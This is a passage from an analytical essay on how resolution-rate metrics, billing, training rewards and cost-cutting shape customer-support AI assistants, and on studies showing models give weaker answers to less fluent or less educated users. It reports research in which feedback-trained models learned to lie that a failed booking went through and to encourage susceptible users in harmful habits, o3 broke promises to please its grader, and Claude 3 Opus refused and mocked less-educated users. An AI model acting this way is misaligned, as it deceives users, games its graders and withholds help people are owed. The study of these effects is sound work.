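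Zendesk instead changed which conversations it counts as resolved. *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) distinguishes two types of automated resolution. In a "contained" resolution, the assistant handles a meaningful request with no human involvement or follow-up. A "verified" resolution also needs signals that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Until May 18, 2026, Zendesk's main rate counted only verified resolutions, and since then it has counted both. For an operator with 450 verified and 150 contained resolutions in 1,000 conversations, the rate would have risen from 45% to 60%. Zendesk warned customers to expect a rise, shows the two types separately and charges only for verified resolutions.

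### Paying for each resolution

Fin costs $0.99 per resolution, with at most one charge per conversation. Zendesk includes a number of automated resolutions in each plan and sells operators more if needed. The argument for this pricing is that the vendor earns nothing when its assistant fails, so it has a reason to build one that works.

The operator, however, pays for each conversation that meets the vendor's definition of success. In the 100-user example, at Fin's price and with silence counted as success, the vendor would earn $85.14 for 86 solved cases if the assistant made a full effort, and $88.11 for 74 if it cut confused users short. The operator's cost per solved case would rise from $0.99 to $1.19.

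Operators therefore have some reason to check their bills. A Zendesk customer commenting under the company's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions* looked at 100 tickets and found that about 30% had not been resolved automatically. The customer also pointed out that staff can take more than 72 hours to reply in busy periods. Under the older guide's rules for emailed articles, a request could count as resolved if the user clicked on a suggested article and heard nothing from staff for 72 hours. An understaffed operator might record more resolutions because its staff were slow to reply. This was only one customer's check, and Zendesk has since changed its system.

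Even the vendor, Intercom, has misstated the rules for counting resolutions. After a complaint from bosbeest (2025) in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, Intercom admitted that it had wrongly told customers at an event in May 2025 that a reply from a member of staff would stop a conversation from counting as a Fin resolution. In fact, Intercom still charges for the resolution unless the customer asks for more help.

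However, an operator may not gain much from correcting such errors. Fin estimates that a conversation with a human costs $6 to $12. If the 15 silent users had each asked for a human, at $8 a conversation, the operator would have paid $120 instead of the $14.85 it paid for the false resolutions. The operator loses from the mistake only if enough of these users come back or take their business elsewhere.

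### Whether resolution is stricter than containment

Vendors reply that resolution is a stricter test than containment, which counts every contact that ends without a human. Fin says it counts "genuine, positive resolutions" and excludes customers who express dissatisfaction or return with the same problem. Zendesk criticises platforms that count conversations that merely end. Its example is a customer who asks about a refund, hears that refunds take five to seven business days, and never learns whether theirs has been issued.

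The written rules partly support this. If someone says hello and leaves, ignores a clarifying question, or replies that the answer did not help and then gives up, the contact may count as contained, but Fin does not count it as resolved. Zendesk's verified resolutions must also pass a further check.

However, Fin's rule, like containment, counts a frustrated customer who gets a wrong answer and leaves silently as a success. Its billing rules are therefore looser than its description of "genuine" resolutions suggests. A customer who opens a new conversation about the same problem also counts as resolved, because only a return to the old conversation cancels the resolution. Fin has at least made these repeat contacts easier to find. Osmundsen, in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, asked for a report that would count new conversations as repeat contacts, and Intercom marked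 the request as released in June 2026.

Resolution can even be a looser measure than containment. If a member of staff joins after Fin has given an answer, and the customer has not asked for more help, the conversation still counts as resolved, although it would not count as contained because it reached a human. An operator can also set Fin to collect details before a handoff. A customer who asks for a person and then goes silent without giving those details may still count as resolved. This could easily happen to a confused user who does not understand which details are needed.

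Zendesk's main rate has included contained resolutions since May, so the claim of strictness now applies only to its verified figure. A model that checks transcripts can catch an irrelevant or incomplete reply, but it cannot check whether a refund arrived. Zendesk's own refund example would be hard for it to assess, because the reply is relevant and may be true.

Fin cites surveys by Gartner, a research firm, in which 14% of customers felt their issue was fully resolved, while vendors reported 65%. The two figures may cover different companies and questions, so the gap does not measure how many resolutions are false. The rules for counting resolutions suggest that this measure is usually stricter about customers who complain, but often no stricter about those who leave quietly.

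### The US Social Security phone line

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to retired people, people with disabilities and bereaved families. Its national phone line received about 94 million calls in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). One of the agency's goals was to reduce its "average speed of answer", a measure of how long callers wait. Senator Elizabeth Warren doubted the agency's figures and asked for an audit. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics*, published by the SSA Office of the Inspector General in December 2025, reported the results.

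The auditors recalculated the published figures and found them accurate. They also found that service had improved. The average speed of answer fell from 30 minutes in January to 7 in September, and the line served 68 million callers over the year, 65% more than the year before. The auditors credited a new phone platform and staffing changes. In July, when the agency began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the line, the average fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5.

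But the average left out much of the time that callers spent waiting. When the expected wait is more than five minutes, the phone line offers a callback, and the agency records a wait of zero minutes for anyone who accepts the first offer. About 23.8 million callers received callbacks, after an average of 108.6 minutes. Another 9.3 million stayed on hold until an employee answered, after an average of 59 minutes, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. Weighting the two groups by size gives an average of about 95 minutes between asking for an employee and speaking to one, compared with the agency's figure of about 15 minutes for the year. Waiting for a callback is much less tiresome than staying on hold, which is a good reason to report the two waits separately but doesn't justify recording the wait for a callback as zero.

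About 25 million calls ended without any service, and their waits did not enter the average either. Some callers hung up, typically after 22 to 38 minutes depending on the month. Others did not pick up when the system tried three times to call them back, or reached a full line and heard a message asking them to call later. The agency also cancelled any callback that staff had not made by the end of the day, and did not put the caller in the next day's queue. Someone who tried five times could account for five of these calls.

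Automation, including a chatbot that answers 74 common questions, handled about 35 million calls, just over half of those the agency counted as served. Between May and September, the agency recorded 3.8 million callers who hung up on the automated system without completing anything, so it did not count everyone who gave up there as served. But it offered no post-call survey to people who dealt only with automation, and relied on a website form for their feedback. Among callers who spoke to an employee and answered the survey, 87% said their first contact had resolved the issue, but that figure doesn't measure whether the automated answers helped anyone. The audit also doesn't separate callers by need, so we can't tell from it whether confused callers gave up more often than others.

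The agency also stopped publishing some of these figures. Its website began showing hold times and callback times in March 2025, but by July it had removed both and kept the average speed of answer. Agency staff told the auditors that the choice reflected what successive leaders considered most important. According to Nextgov, Commissioner Frank Bisignano told lawmakers that the agency had changed the figures to avoid discouraging people from calling.

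The Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) treated the audit as a vindication. It stressed that the figures were accurate and service had improved, but it called the average speed of answer the "average wait time". Bisignano also defended automation and callbacks as what people now expect. MyChesCo's *SSA's Stunning Year-End Shakeup* reports that nearly 90% of calls were "resolved" in one of these two ways. In the audit's figures for fiscal 2025, automation and callbacks account for 86% of callers served but only 63% of calls received.

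Results improved the following year. The table compares the October-to-April period in three fiscal years, using figures the Social Security Administration sent to Congress. Calls not served are calls received minus callers served.

| National line, October to April | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls received (millions) | 48.2 | 58.8 | 48.3 |
| Served by employees (millions) | 16.3 | 17.5 | 22.9 |
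| Served by automation (millions) | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.2 |
| Not served (millions) | 25.2 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| Share not served | 52% | 28% | 25% |
| Average speed of answer (minutes) | 34.0 | 20.3 | 8.4 |

The share of calls that ended without service halved in two years. Between 2025 and 2026, however, it fell by only 3 percentage points, while the average wait for an answer fell by more than half. The true drop in the share not served was probably larger, because for part of fiscal 2025 the agency counted each automated response as a separate call and so overstated how many callers it had served.

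Critics cited in ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) argue that temporary staff transfers have moved the bottlenecks elsewhere. In The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* (2026), Kathleen Romig of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, said such dramatic gains were hard to believe after the agency had cut so many staff. The agency's table partly supports the critics, since field-office employees answered 11.8 million calls in the 2026 period, down from 14.7 million two years earlier. But employees on the national line and in field offices together still answered about 12% more calls.

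The average speed of answer for fiscal 2026 was 5.6 minutes, and automation handled 40% of calls, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). The Social Security Administration (2026) announced an average of 0.6 minutes for July alone. If an accepted callback still counts as zero, the July average could mean that nearly everyone got through in about half a minute, or that 19 callers in 20 accepted a callback and the other one held for 12 minutes. The announcement gives neither the average time to a callback nor the number of callers who gave up.

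## How a target changes what the assistant does

An operator that wants a shorter handle time or a higher resolution rate has to change its assistant or get the vendor to change it. It can rewrite the assistant's instructions, test several versions and keep one, train the model on a score, or cut the computation behind each reply.

### Written instructions

The quickest way to change what the assistant does is to add a sentence to its prompt, such as a limit of 60 words per reply or an instruction to close the chat after five messages. The software gives the model this text before every reply, so the rule takes effect at once and applies to every user.

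A word limit works much like the uniform turn limit described earlier. Sixty words are enough to tell Irene that her refund is on its way, but too few to cover all of Tomas's topics properly, so the assistant has to leave out all but one or treat them all badly.

Models also differ in how literally they follow instructions. When Nubank moved its card-delivery assistant from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, Gupta and colleagues found that the newer model stopped looking up the customer's data before replying. The older model had done this without being told to, and adding one sentence to the instructions fixed the problem. A newer model might also apply a brevity rule strictly where an older one would have made an exception for a confused customer. Switching models could then change who gets helped, even if the rule stayed the same.

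Nubank's results show no sign of harm. The GPT-5 version wrote longer answers and failed the bank's conciseness check more often than the GPT-4.1 version, yet it did better with real customers. A later version, described by Alcobaça and colleagues, had prompt rules for concise responses, routing and personalisation. Its average failure rate across five quality checks on real chats was 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for the previous version. But it also ran on a newer model, and conciseness was one of the five checks, so brevity may explain little of the improvement.

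The conciseness check is a language model that passes or fails each chat. Nubank tuned the model's instructions using 246 examples labelled by operations analysts, and its verdicts then matched the analysts' about 77% of the time. A grader like this could easily fail a long explanation that Tomas needed.

### Choosing between versions

An operator can also end up with an assistant that neglects confused users even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to. This can happen when the operator builds several versions, gives each to a random share of customers and keeps the one with the best figures. The versions will differ, partly by accident, in how they treat people like Tomas. In the 100-user example, with silent departures counted as solved, the version that cuts confused users short would score 89% and the one that makes a full effort would score 86%.

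Nubank's recent work is the best-documented case of selection. The bank first tests each candidate version of its assistant in conversations with simulated customers, and the simulator generates plausible results for the assistant's tool calls. Language models then grade the conversations, and candidates that beat the current version on the chosen criteria advance to a live test.

A redesigned assistant that handles all kinds of card requests was judged on whether it transferred conversations to a human unnecessarily. The first version did so in 22.4% of simulated conversations. Two of the revisions did worse, at 34.0%, and the fifth version did best, at 16.0%. In the live test that followed, the redesigned assistant had a self-service rate 4.90 percentage points higher than the older card-delivery assistant and a transactional Net Promoter Score 36.69 points higher. These gains reflect everything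 that had changed between the two assistants.

This criterion counts unnecessary transfers but not missed ones, so an assistant that never transferred anybody would get a perfect score. The live satisfaction score offers some protection against this, since a gain of nearly 37 points is hard to reconcile with an assistant that mostly worked by refusing to transfer people who needed it, but it protects a small group of users much less.

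The second change replaced the model inside the assistant. Nubank compared 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. Graders checked whether the assistant gathered the right information, reissued cards properly, looked up the case's status and completed the case. This time they did not grade conciseness or transfers. The bank chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). It left 22.6% of the simulated cases incomplete, compared with 37.6% for the GPT-5.2 model then in use, but it failed the status check 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4%. The bank improved the prompt to reduce these failures, then tested the new model live. The self-service rate rose by 8.82 points, and the satisfaction score changed by −1.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.97 to 1.55.

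Alcobaça and colleagues do not split either result by type of customer, so the averages could hide a loss for some. Suppose the wordiest tenth of customers answered the survey as often as everyone else. If their satisfaction score fell by 12 points and nobody else's changed, the overall score would fall by 1.2, which chance could also produce. Nubank's test was large enough to detect the 12-point drop in that group's own score. An estimate for a tenth of the sample has a margin of error about √10, or 3.2, times as wide as the estimate for everyone. That would be roughly ±9 points for the satisfaction score and ±3 for the self-service rate.

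The simulated customers only partly make up for this. They wrote a median of 111 words, compared with 19 for real customers, so the screening did expose candidates to wordy people. But in the sample that Nubank compared with real chats, no simulated customer sent more than eight messages. Tomas sent ten, and first mentioned his earlier contact in the eighth.

Other operators base their choices on different measures. According to OpenAI, Intercom (now Fin) used live tests of resolution rate and customer satisfaction to choose between OpenAI's models. *CARE* (2026) describes a system in which the deciding measure is user satisfaction. The rate of escalation to staff is only a secondary signal, because an appropriate handoff is a correct outcome. Graders also inspect each decision in a chat, so a chat can count as a bad case even if it reached the right result.

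The choice of figure matters because one figure can change a lot while another barely changes. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a live test in which the share of replies offering to connect the user to a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, while the share of users who actually reached one fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%. An operator that selected on the first figure would have seen a much larger improvement than one that selected on the second.

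### Training on outcomes and ratings

Training changes the model itself. In one widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, the model writes several replies to the same conversation, a grader scores them, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. Because each reply is compared only with other replies to the same customer, the model can learn to respond differently to Irene and Tomas.

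The 100-user example shows how a target could produce such a split. Suppose the desk scores 1 point for each solved case and loses a fraction of a point for each minute it spends. It can solve 70% of confused users' problems by spending 15 minutes on each, or 10% by spending 3 minutes on each.

| Average score per confused user | Full effort | Cut short |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for time | 0.70 | 0.10 |
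| Penalty of 0.06 a minute | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| No penalty, but silence counts as solved | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Full effort with confused users adds 0.05 solved cases per extra minute, so cutting them short scores higher under any penalty above 0.05 a minute. A plain user's four-minute chat still scores 0.66 under the penalty in the table. The last row is more troubling because it has no efficiency term. If 15 of the 18 users left without a solution leave without complaining, and the grader counts silence as success, cutting confused users short still scores higher.

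*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* sets out a real reward in unusual detail. T-Tech trained an assistant that answers questions about a referral programme, with the aim of closing more conversations without a human while keeping critical errors below 5%. Leaving out a bonus for consulting the right documents and a penalty for length, the reward for a written reply is

R = p(0.3 + 0.7c) × w.

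Here p measures how well the evidence the assistant looked up supports its claims, and c measures how much of the human operator's verified information the reply covers. The factor w starts at 1 and can fall as low as 0.4 if the reply breaks rules or misses what the customer needs. T-Tech caps p at 0.6 for replies with no factual claims, including those that only ask a clarifying question.

In this example, the assistant must check the customer's records, the customer has not asked for a human, and the human operator replied to the customer with facts that the assistant could verify. The formula gives the following scores.

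| What the assistant does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gives an accurate answer that covers all those facts | 1.00 |
| Gives an accurate answer to the wrong question, breaking no other rule | 0.27 |
| Asks a sensible clarifying question | 0.18 |
| Hands the customer to a human | 0 |

The zero comes from a separate rule. A handoff earns credit if the customer's latest message contains words that ask for a human. Otherwise, it earns credit only when the case calls for no documents and none of the model's sampled attempts looked up customer data. The rule therefore gives the model little reason to hand over a customer who is lost but doesn't think to ask for a human.

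The assistant answered more often after training. T-Tech tested it on 500 conversations that its old rule-based bot had passed to staff. These were probably harder than average. The trained assistant gave a written answer in 88.9% of them, up from 72.3% before training, but its responses addressed the customer's need in 71.5% of cases, down from 89.0%. Graders flagged 8.6% of its answers for unsupported claims, distortions or broken rules, down from 68.6% before training.

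In live use, the new system closed 80.8% of conversations without a human, compared with 63.3% for the old bot. The share of customers who came back within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. The gap was smaller within five days, when 39.8% came back with the new system and 42.7% with the old bot. Satisfaction was slightly lower with the new system, though the difference could be due to chance. Fewer repeat contacts are a good sign, since an assistant that turned people away without helping them would tend to see more. But the study doesn't break down the results by type of customer. The live test also can't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two systems differed in their tools and design as well as their training.

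Fin's models learn from de-identified logs of real customer conversations, according to Doyle in *AI model training and fine-tuning*. VentureBeat reports that the company also built reinforcement learning systems, which train a model using scores, around real resolution outcomes. If those outcomes include assumed resolutions, in which the customer simply left, the last row of the first table applies.

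Fin reports that its newest model, Apex 2.0, produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations (invented statements) than the previous version. Tomas's first chat would not have counted as a confirmed resolution. A model trained on confirmed resolutions would not be rewarded when customers leave without replying, although it would learn mostly from those who reply.

### Learning whom to treat differently

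Using customers' ratings as the target instead of resolution counts can also lead an assistant to serve some users badly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes small language models trained on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed their problems as if with a therapist. Most approved of sound advice, but some approved when the model encouraged them in harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while treating everyone else properly. It did so even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

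The model in this experiment told susceptible users what they wanted to hear, which is different from giving confused users less help. But the experiment shows that training can teach a model to single out a group far smaller than the 20% of confused users in the 100-user example. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the change, so an operator that ran only general checks would have missed it.

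In another of their settings, closer to customer support, a simulated user asked for a booking and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when they were told about the error. They could not see the tool's output, and the assistant learned to tell them the booking had gone through. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying and began talking users out of booking instead. End-of-chat ratings could likewise reward an assistant for telling Tomas that his extra charge would disappear by itself.

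These were models of 8 to 27 billion parameters, far weaker than current ones, and the users were simulated. More recently, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested what a much stronger model, OpenAI's o3, was aiming for. The researchers took versions of o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, which taught one copy that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and taught the other the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

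The version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Continued training made the model's behavior depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied by test.

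A support model trained on resolution counts might likewise learn to aim for a higher count. If it had learned that silence counts as success, it would favour replies after which users stop writing, even in situations that never came up in training. Højmark and colleagues did not test customer support, however, and they note that a model may pursue its grader's approval in some settings but not others.

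### Rewarding a good question

An assistant can often help someone like Tomas most by asking which charge looks wrong. T-Tech's reward gives that question 0.18 because it scores one reply at a time, and the question helps two or three messages later. When the human operator gave no verifiable facts, perhaps because they also asked a question, a fitting question can score 0.6, compared with 0.3 for an accurate but misdirected answer. The assistant can therefore learn to ask questions, but mainly in situations where staff used to ask them.

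Human operators in T-Tech's records asked roughly one question for every five replies, and an automated check found 93% of their questions justified. Standalone questions, handoffs and exits to other services together made up only 11% of the trained assistant's responses in the 500 test cases, though its written answers may also have contained questions. In live chats, experts found questions unrelated to the customer's needs in 3.2% of the trained assistant's interactions, compared with 7.6% of the old bot's. Unrelated advice rose from 4.4% with the old bot to 6.6% with the trained assistant, but the increase could be due to chance.

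Scoring the whole conversation would measure the value of a question more accurately. Suppose the assistant has a 90% chance of correctly guessing what Irene wants and a 10% chance of guessing what Tomas wants, and that asking a question would raise either chance to 95%. If each extra turn lowers the score by 0.1, asking Irene reduces the expected score from 0.90 to 0.85, while asking Tomas raises it from 0.10 to 0.85. Training on this score would teach the assistant to ask only when it is unsure.

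Such training is harder to run because somebody has to supply the rest of the conversation. In 2024, Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten steps and found it unstable. The experiment by Chen, Wu and Leskovec described earlier suggests that training can now deal with at least part of the problem.

Fin says that Apex 2.0 asks for clarification instead of guessing. Its billing rules create the opposite incentive, because the company earns money if a customer stops replying after a wrong guess but not after a clarifying question. Judging the model by confirmed resolutions removes this conflict, because a customer who stops replying then doesn't count as a resolution in either case.

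### Saving on computation

Many current models generate reasoning before they reply, and an operator can save money and time by limiting it. T-Tech measured the effect of limiting reasoning on its trained assistant, using the same 500 conversations.

| Limit on reasoning | Answers flagged as unreliable | Responses that addressed the need | Tokens at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 15.3% | 58.3% | 1,081 |
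| 1,000 tokens | 12.7% | 74.1% | 1,521 |
| 3,000 tokens | 10.3% | 73.1% | 1,931 |
| 5,000 tokens | 8.6% | 71.5% | 1,937 |
| No limit | 8.4% | 73.5% | 2,684 |

Turning reasoning off harmed responses the most. The first 1,000 tokens of reasoning raised the share of responses that addressed the customer's need by nearly 16 percentage points. Further reasoning had no consistent effect on that share but continued to make answers more reliable. T-Tech chose a limit of 5,000 tokens, which barely lowered either measure.

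Nubank found a similar pattern with another model, Nemotron-3-Super. Turning reasoning on reduced its average failure score from 42.9 to 31.3, largely because the model fetched the company record it needed in 94% of cases instead of 16%. Storing the model's numbers less precisely, another common way to cut costs, made no measurable difference. The choice of cost-cutting method can therefore affect how often the assistant looks up the information it needs.

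A length penalty applies the efficiency target during training. If T-Tech's model generates T tokens while working on a reply, and T is over 5,000, the reward is multiplied by (5,000/T)², so using 10,000 tokens cuts the reward to a quarter. Only 1% of attempts by GPT-5.5, the model that T-Tech used for comparison, exceeded the threshold. Adding this penalty, along with others for malformed output, changed each average result by at most one point. This suggests that typical customers are not much affected, but it is less informative about the rarest ones. If a limit affects one case in a hundred, the assistant could fail all of those cases and the average would change by only about a point.

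An operator can also use a cheaper model for queries that look easy. The program that chooses the model is called a router and is often a small classifier. To build one, engineers run both models on past queries, record whether the cheap model's answer was good enough, and train the classifier to predict this from the wording of the query. The router then uses the cheap model when the predicted chance of a good answer is above a threshold. To save more money, the operator lowers the threshold.

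A router that worked this way would give Tomas the cheap model, because his first message is about a card that a shop declined, which is a common question with a standard answer. If the router decides only once per chat, the cheap model will still be answering when he raises the difficult part, the second charge, in his seventh message. A terse opening such as "it's happened again" would be even easier to misjudge. A long, rambling one might look difficult and get the stronger model, so not every confused user would lose out. Deciding again at each message would help Tomas, as would checking whether he had been in touch recently.

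A router can be accurate on average and still misroute many confused users. Fin reports over 98% accuracy for a related program that decides whether to pass a conversation to staff. If one user in 20 is confused and all the errors affect those users, a router that is right 98% of the time would misroute 40% of them.

Cheaper models are not always worse. Nubank's replacement model raised the self-service rate and cut the time taken by the slowest replies by 25%. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* calls the first Apex the best, fastest and cheapest model for customer service. Fin also uses a small model to condense a rambling exchange into a clear statement of the problem, which costs 12.5% less than using a leading general model. This cheaper model helps Tomas if it picks out the second charge.

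The financial case for limiting computation is also weakening fast. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In the earlier example, full effort cost 40 cents of the assistant's time for each additional case solved. At Epoch's rate, this would fall to 3 cents after one year and about a quarter of a cent after two. A conversation with a human still costs $6 to $12 by Fin's estimate, so operators now have much more to gain from avoiding handoffs than from saving tokens. Speed will remain a reason to limit reasoning, since customers dislike waiting.

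### Giving a weaker answer without saying so

Model developers publish guidelines for their models' behavior that bear on whether an assistant may quietly do less. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models treats it as dishonest to deliver a watered-down result while pretending otherwise. Operators may restrict what Claude does, but Claude should still tell users what it cannot help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should by default not mislead users, including by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. Models should also weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking the user.

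Rules like these apply to what a model knowingly does. A small model that does its best with Tomas's ten messages breaks none of them, even if the operator chose it to save money and a larger model would have found the second charge. If the operator instead told the assistant to close every chat after five messages, the assistant could presumably obey under Anthropic's rules, but it would have to tell Tomas that it was stopping without having solved his problem.

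## Experiments on users who are hard to understand or easy to underrate

A model can also give some users weaker answers when no operator has set an efficiency target. Researchers test for this by giving a model the same problem several times and changing only who the user seems to be, how they write, or how the facts come out over a conversation. None of the experiments described here varied an efficiency target, so they measure gaps that may exist before an operator sets any limit on words, turns or handoffs.

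### Who the user seems to be

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put different short user biographies in front of the same multiple-choice questions. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country of origin. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3-8B answered 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The models also answered every question without a biography as a baseline.

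On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than at baseline. On the science questions, where the models scored higher, Claude did clearly worse for less educated users, while GPT-4's small drop could be due to chance. Accuracy fell most for non-native speakers with little schooling. Country of origin mattered less. Among highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences. Claude did worse for the Iranians but better than baseline for both Chinese users and the American man, so including a biography does not always lower accuracy.

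Claude also declined to answer some users far more often than others.

| Share of questions refused | No biography | Less educated foreign user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| Llama 3-8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

The other two models did not refuse these users more often, so the problem was specific to Claude. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users and in under 1% of those to highly educated ones. Some replies imitated broken English. Claude also refused to discuss certain subjects, including nuclear power, anatomy and drugs, with less educated users from Iran or Russia.

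Real customers seldom begin by describing their schooling, and a language model wrote most of the biographies. Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that such biographies tend towards caricature, which may exaggerate the effect. But they also point to ChatGPT's memory, which carries details about a user from one conversation into the next. A support assistant, too, is often given a customer's record before its first reply, so the setting may be less artificial than it looks.

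The age of the models is a bigger problem. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the work in conference proceedings in March 2026, but the three models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a repeat on current models. The closest study changes the wording of the question and leaves out the biography.

### How the user writes

*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 low-risk health questions, such as who can have the HPV vaccine and how it protects them. One version of each question used correct medical terms and a clear structure, and the other asked for the same information in less technical, less orderly wording, as someone with low health literacy might. The researchers also varied the language (English or Chinese), the formality and the opening phrases, which produced 4,320 prompts. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B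 answered all of them.

Outright refusal had disappeared, and all five models had almost perfect scores for not deflecting questions. Medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But the low-literacy wording raised the score for omitted substance by 0.117 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst. The score rose in every model, by between 0.081 and 0.152. The wording also made answers less complete and less useful as a guide to what to do next.

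An average difference of 0.117 is equivalent to about 12 answers in 100 scoring a full point worse. This is small compared with the 0.79 difference between the best and worst of the five models, so a low-literacy user would gain more from a better model than from better wording. Informality had no effect on omissions (−0.003), which suggests that the models were responding to the missing technical terms and structure rather than to a chatty tone.

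Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, did the scoring, and it matched human scorers exactly on 82% of the omission scores they checked. Its instructions were to penalise only missing substance, not plain wording. However, Xu and colleagues did not test what readers understood, and a shorter answer might be better for a reader who would get lost in a complete one.

Fluency seems to matter too. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real chatbot requests from Chinese speakers, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate them into English at skill levels from 1 to 4, set separately for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). Then 34 open-weight models answered 5,000 of the translated prompts, and a judging model, given a clean translation, rated the answers from 1 to 5.

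Each extra point of skill went with an answer that was 0.04 to 0.14 points better, depending on the dimension. A model ten times larger gained about 0.21 points. On the dimension with the largest effect, the difference between the worst level and the best is therefore 0.42 points, about the same as the gain from making the model a hundred times larger. The models tended to answer thin or badly organised prompts with thin or badly organised text, but they did not copy users' spelling mistakes.

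Bad grammar does not seem to cause the worse answers. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of prompts with similar meanings, better grammar went with slightly worse answers and organisation made almost no difference, while content, vocabulary and mechanics still helped. But a prompt with undeveloped ideas gives the model less to work with, and human raters gave 100 of the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, so some of the apparent penalty for poor English may come from lost information. The experiment also stopped after the first reply, before a user could explain further.

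Users who switch to their own language can still get worse answers. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than answers in English, Chinese or Brazilian Portuguese. But on the medical questions used by Xu and colleagues, four of the five models gave fuller answers in Chinese than in English.

#### Real people and a retail assistant

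In most of these tests, models produced the users' wording. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) instead recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to chat with a support agent that ran on GPT-4o. Each participant received written instructions for four shopping tasks, such as changing an order or returning a delivery, from a pool of 18 that ranged from easy to hard. The agent succeeded only if it left the shop's database exactly as it should be and told the customer everything they had to find out.

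Among the Americans, the researchers compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Most groups had about 40 people.

| Tasks completed | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 |
| Ages 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 |
| Ages 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 |
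| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 |

The gap between dialects remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Chance alone could move the figure for the oldest speakers of African American Vernacular English by about 10 points in either direction, because that group had only 22 people with four tasks each. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent completed 46.2% of tasks for Indians, 43.5% for Kenyans and 43.7% for Nigerians, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

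This experiment is the closest of the group to a real support desk, and an 11-point gap would matter to any operator, but its cause is unclear. Race and dialect varied together, and participants reported both themselves, so the wording of their messages may explain only part of the gap. Participants were also following written instructions for someone else's errand, which makes it easier to leave out a detail than when their own money is at stake. The agent was a single model from May 2024, which the researchers chose because it predated the benchmark.

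#### Typos, hesitation and stray spaces

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested much smaller changes. The researchers altered the text of 61 cancer cases with questions from patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, but kept the medical facts the same. Some versions sounded unsure or dramatic. Others had typos, extra spaces or no capital letters, to roughly imitate people who have trouble with computers or with English. GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model then answered, and the researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home.

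Models' answers vary even when the text stays the same, so the researchers reran the original messages and subtracted that variation. The figures below are the percentage points that remain.

| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Dramatic wording | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
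| No capital letters | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Overall accuracy did not change, because the models also made some errors less often. An operator that tracked only accuracy would have missed the extra patients whom the models wrongly told to stay at home. In separate simulated conversations, where the model had to name the illness, typos lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points.

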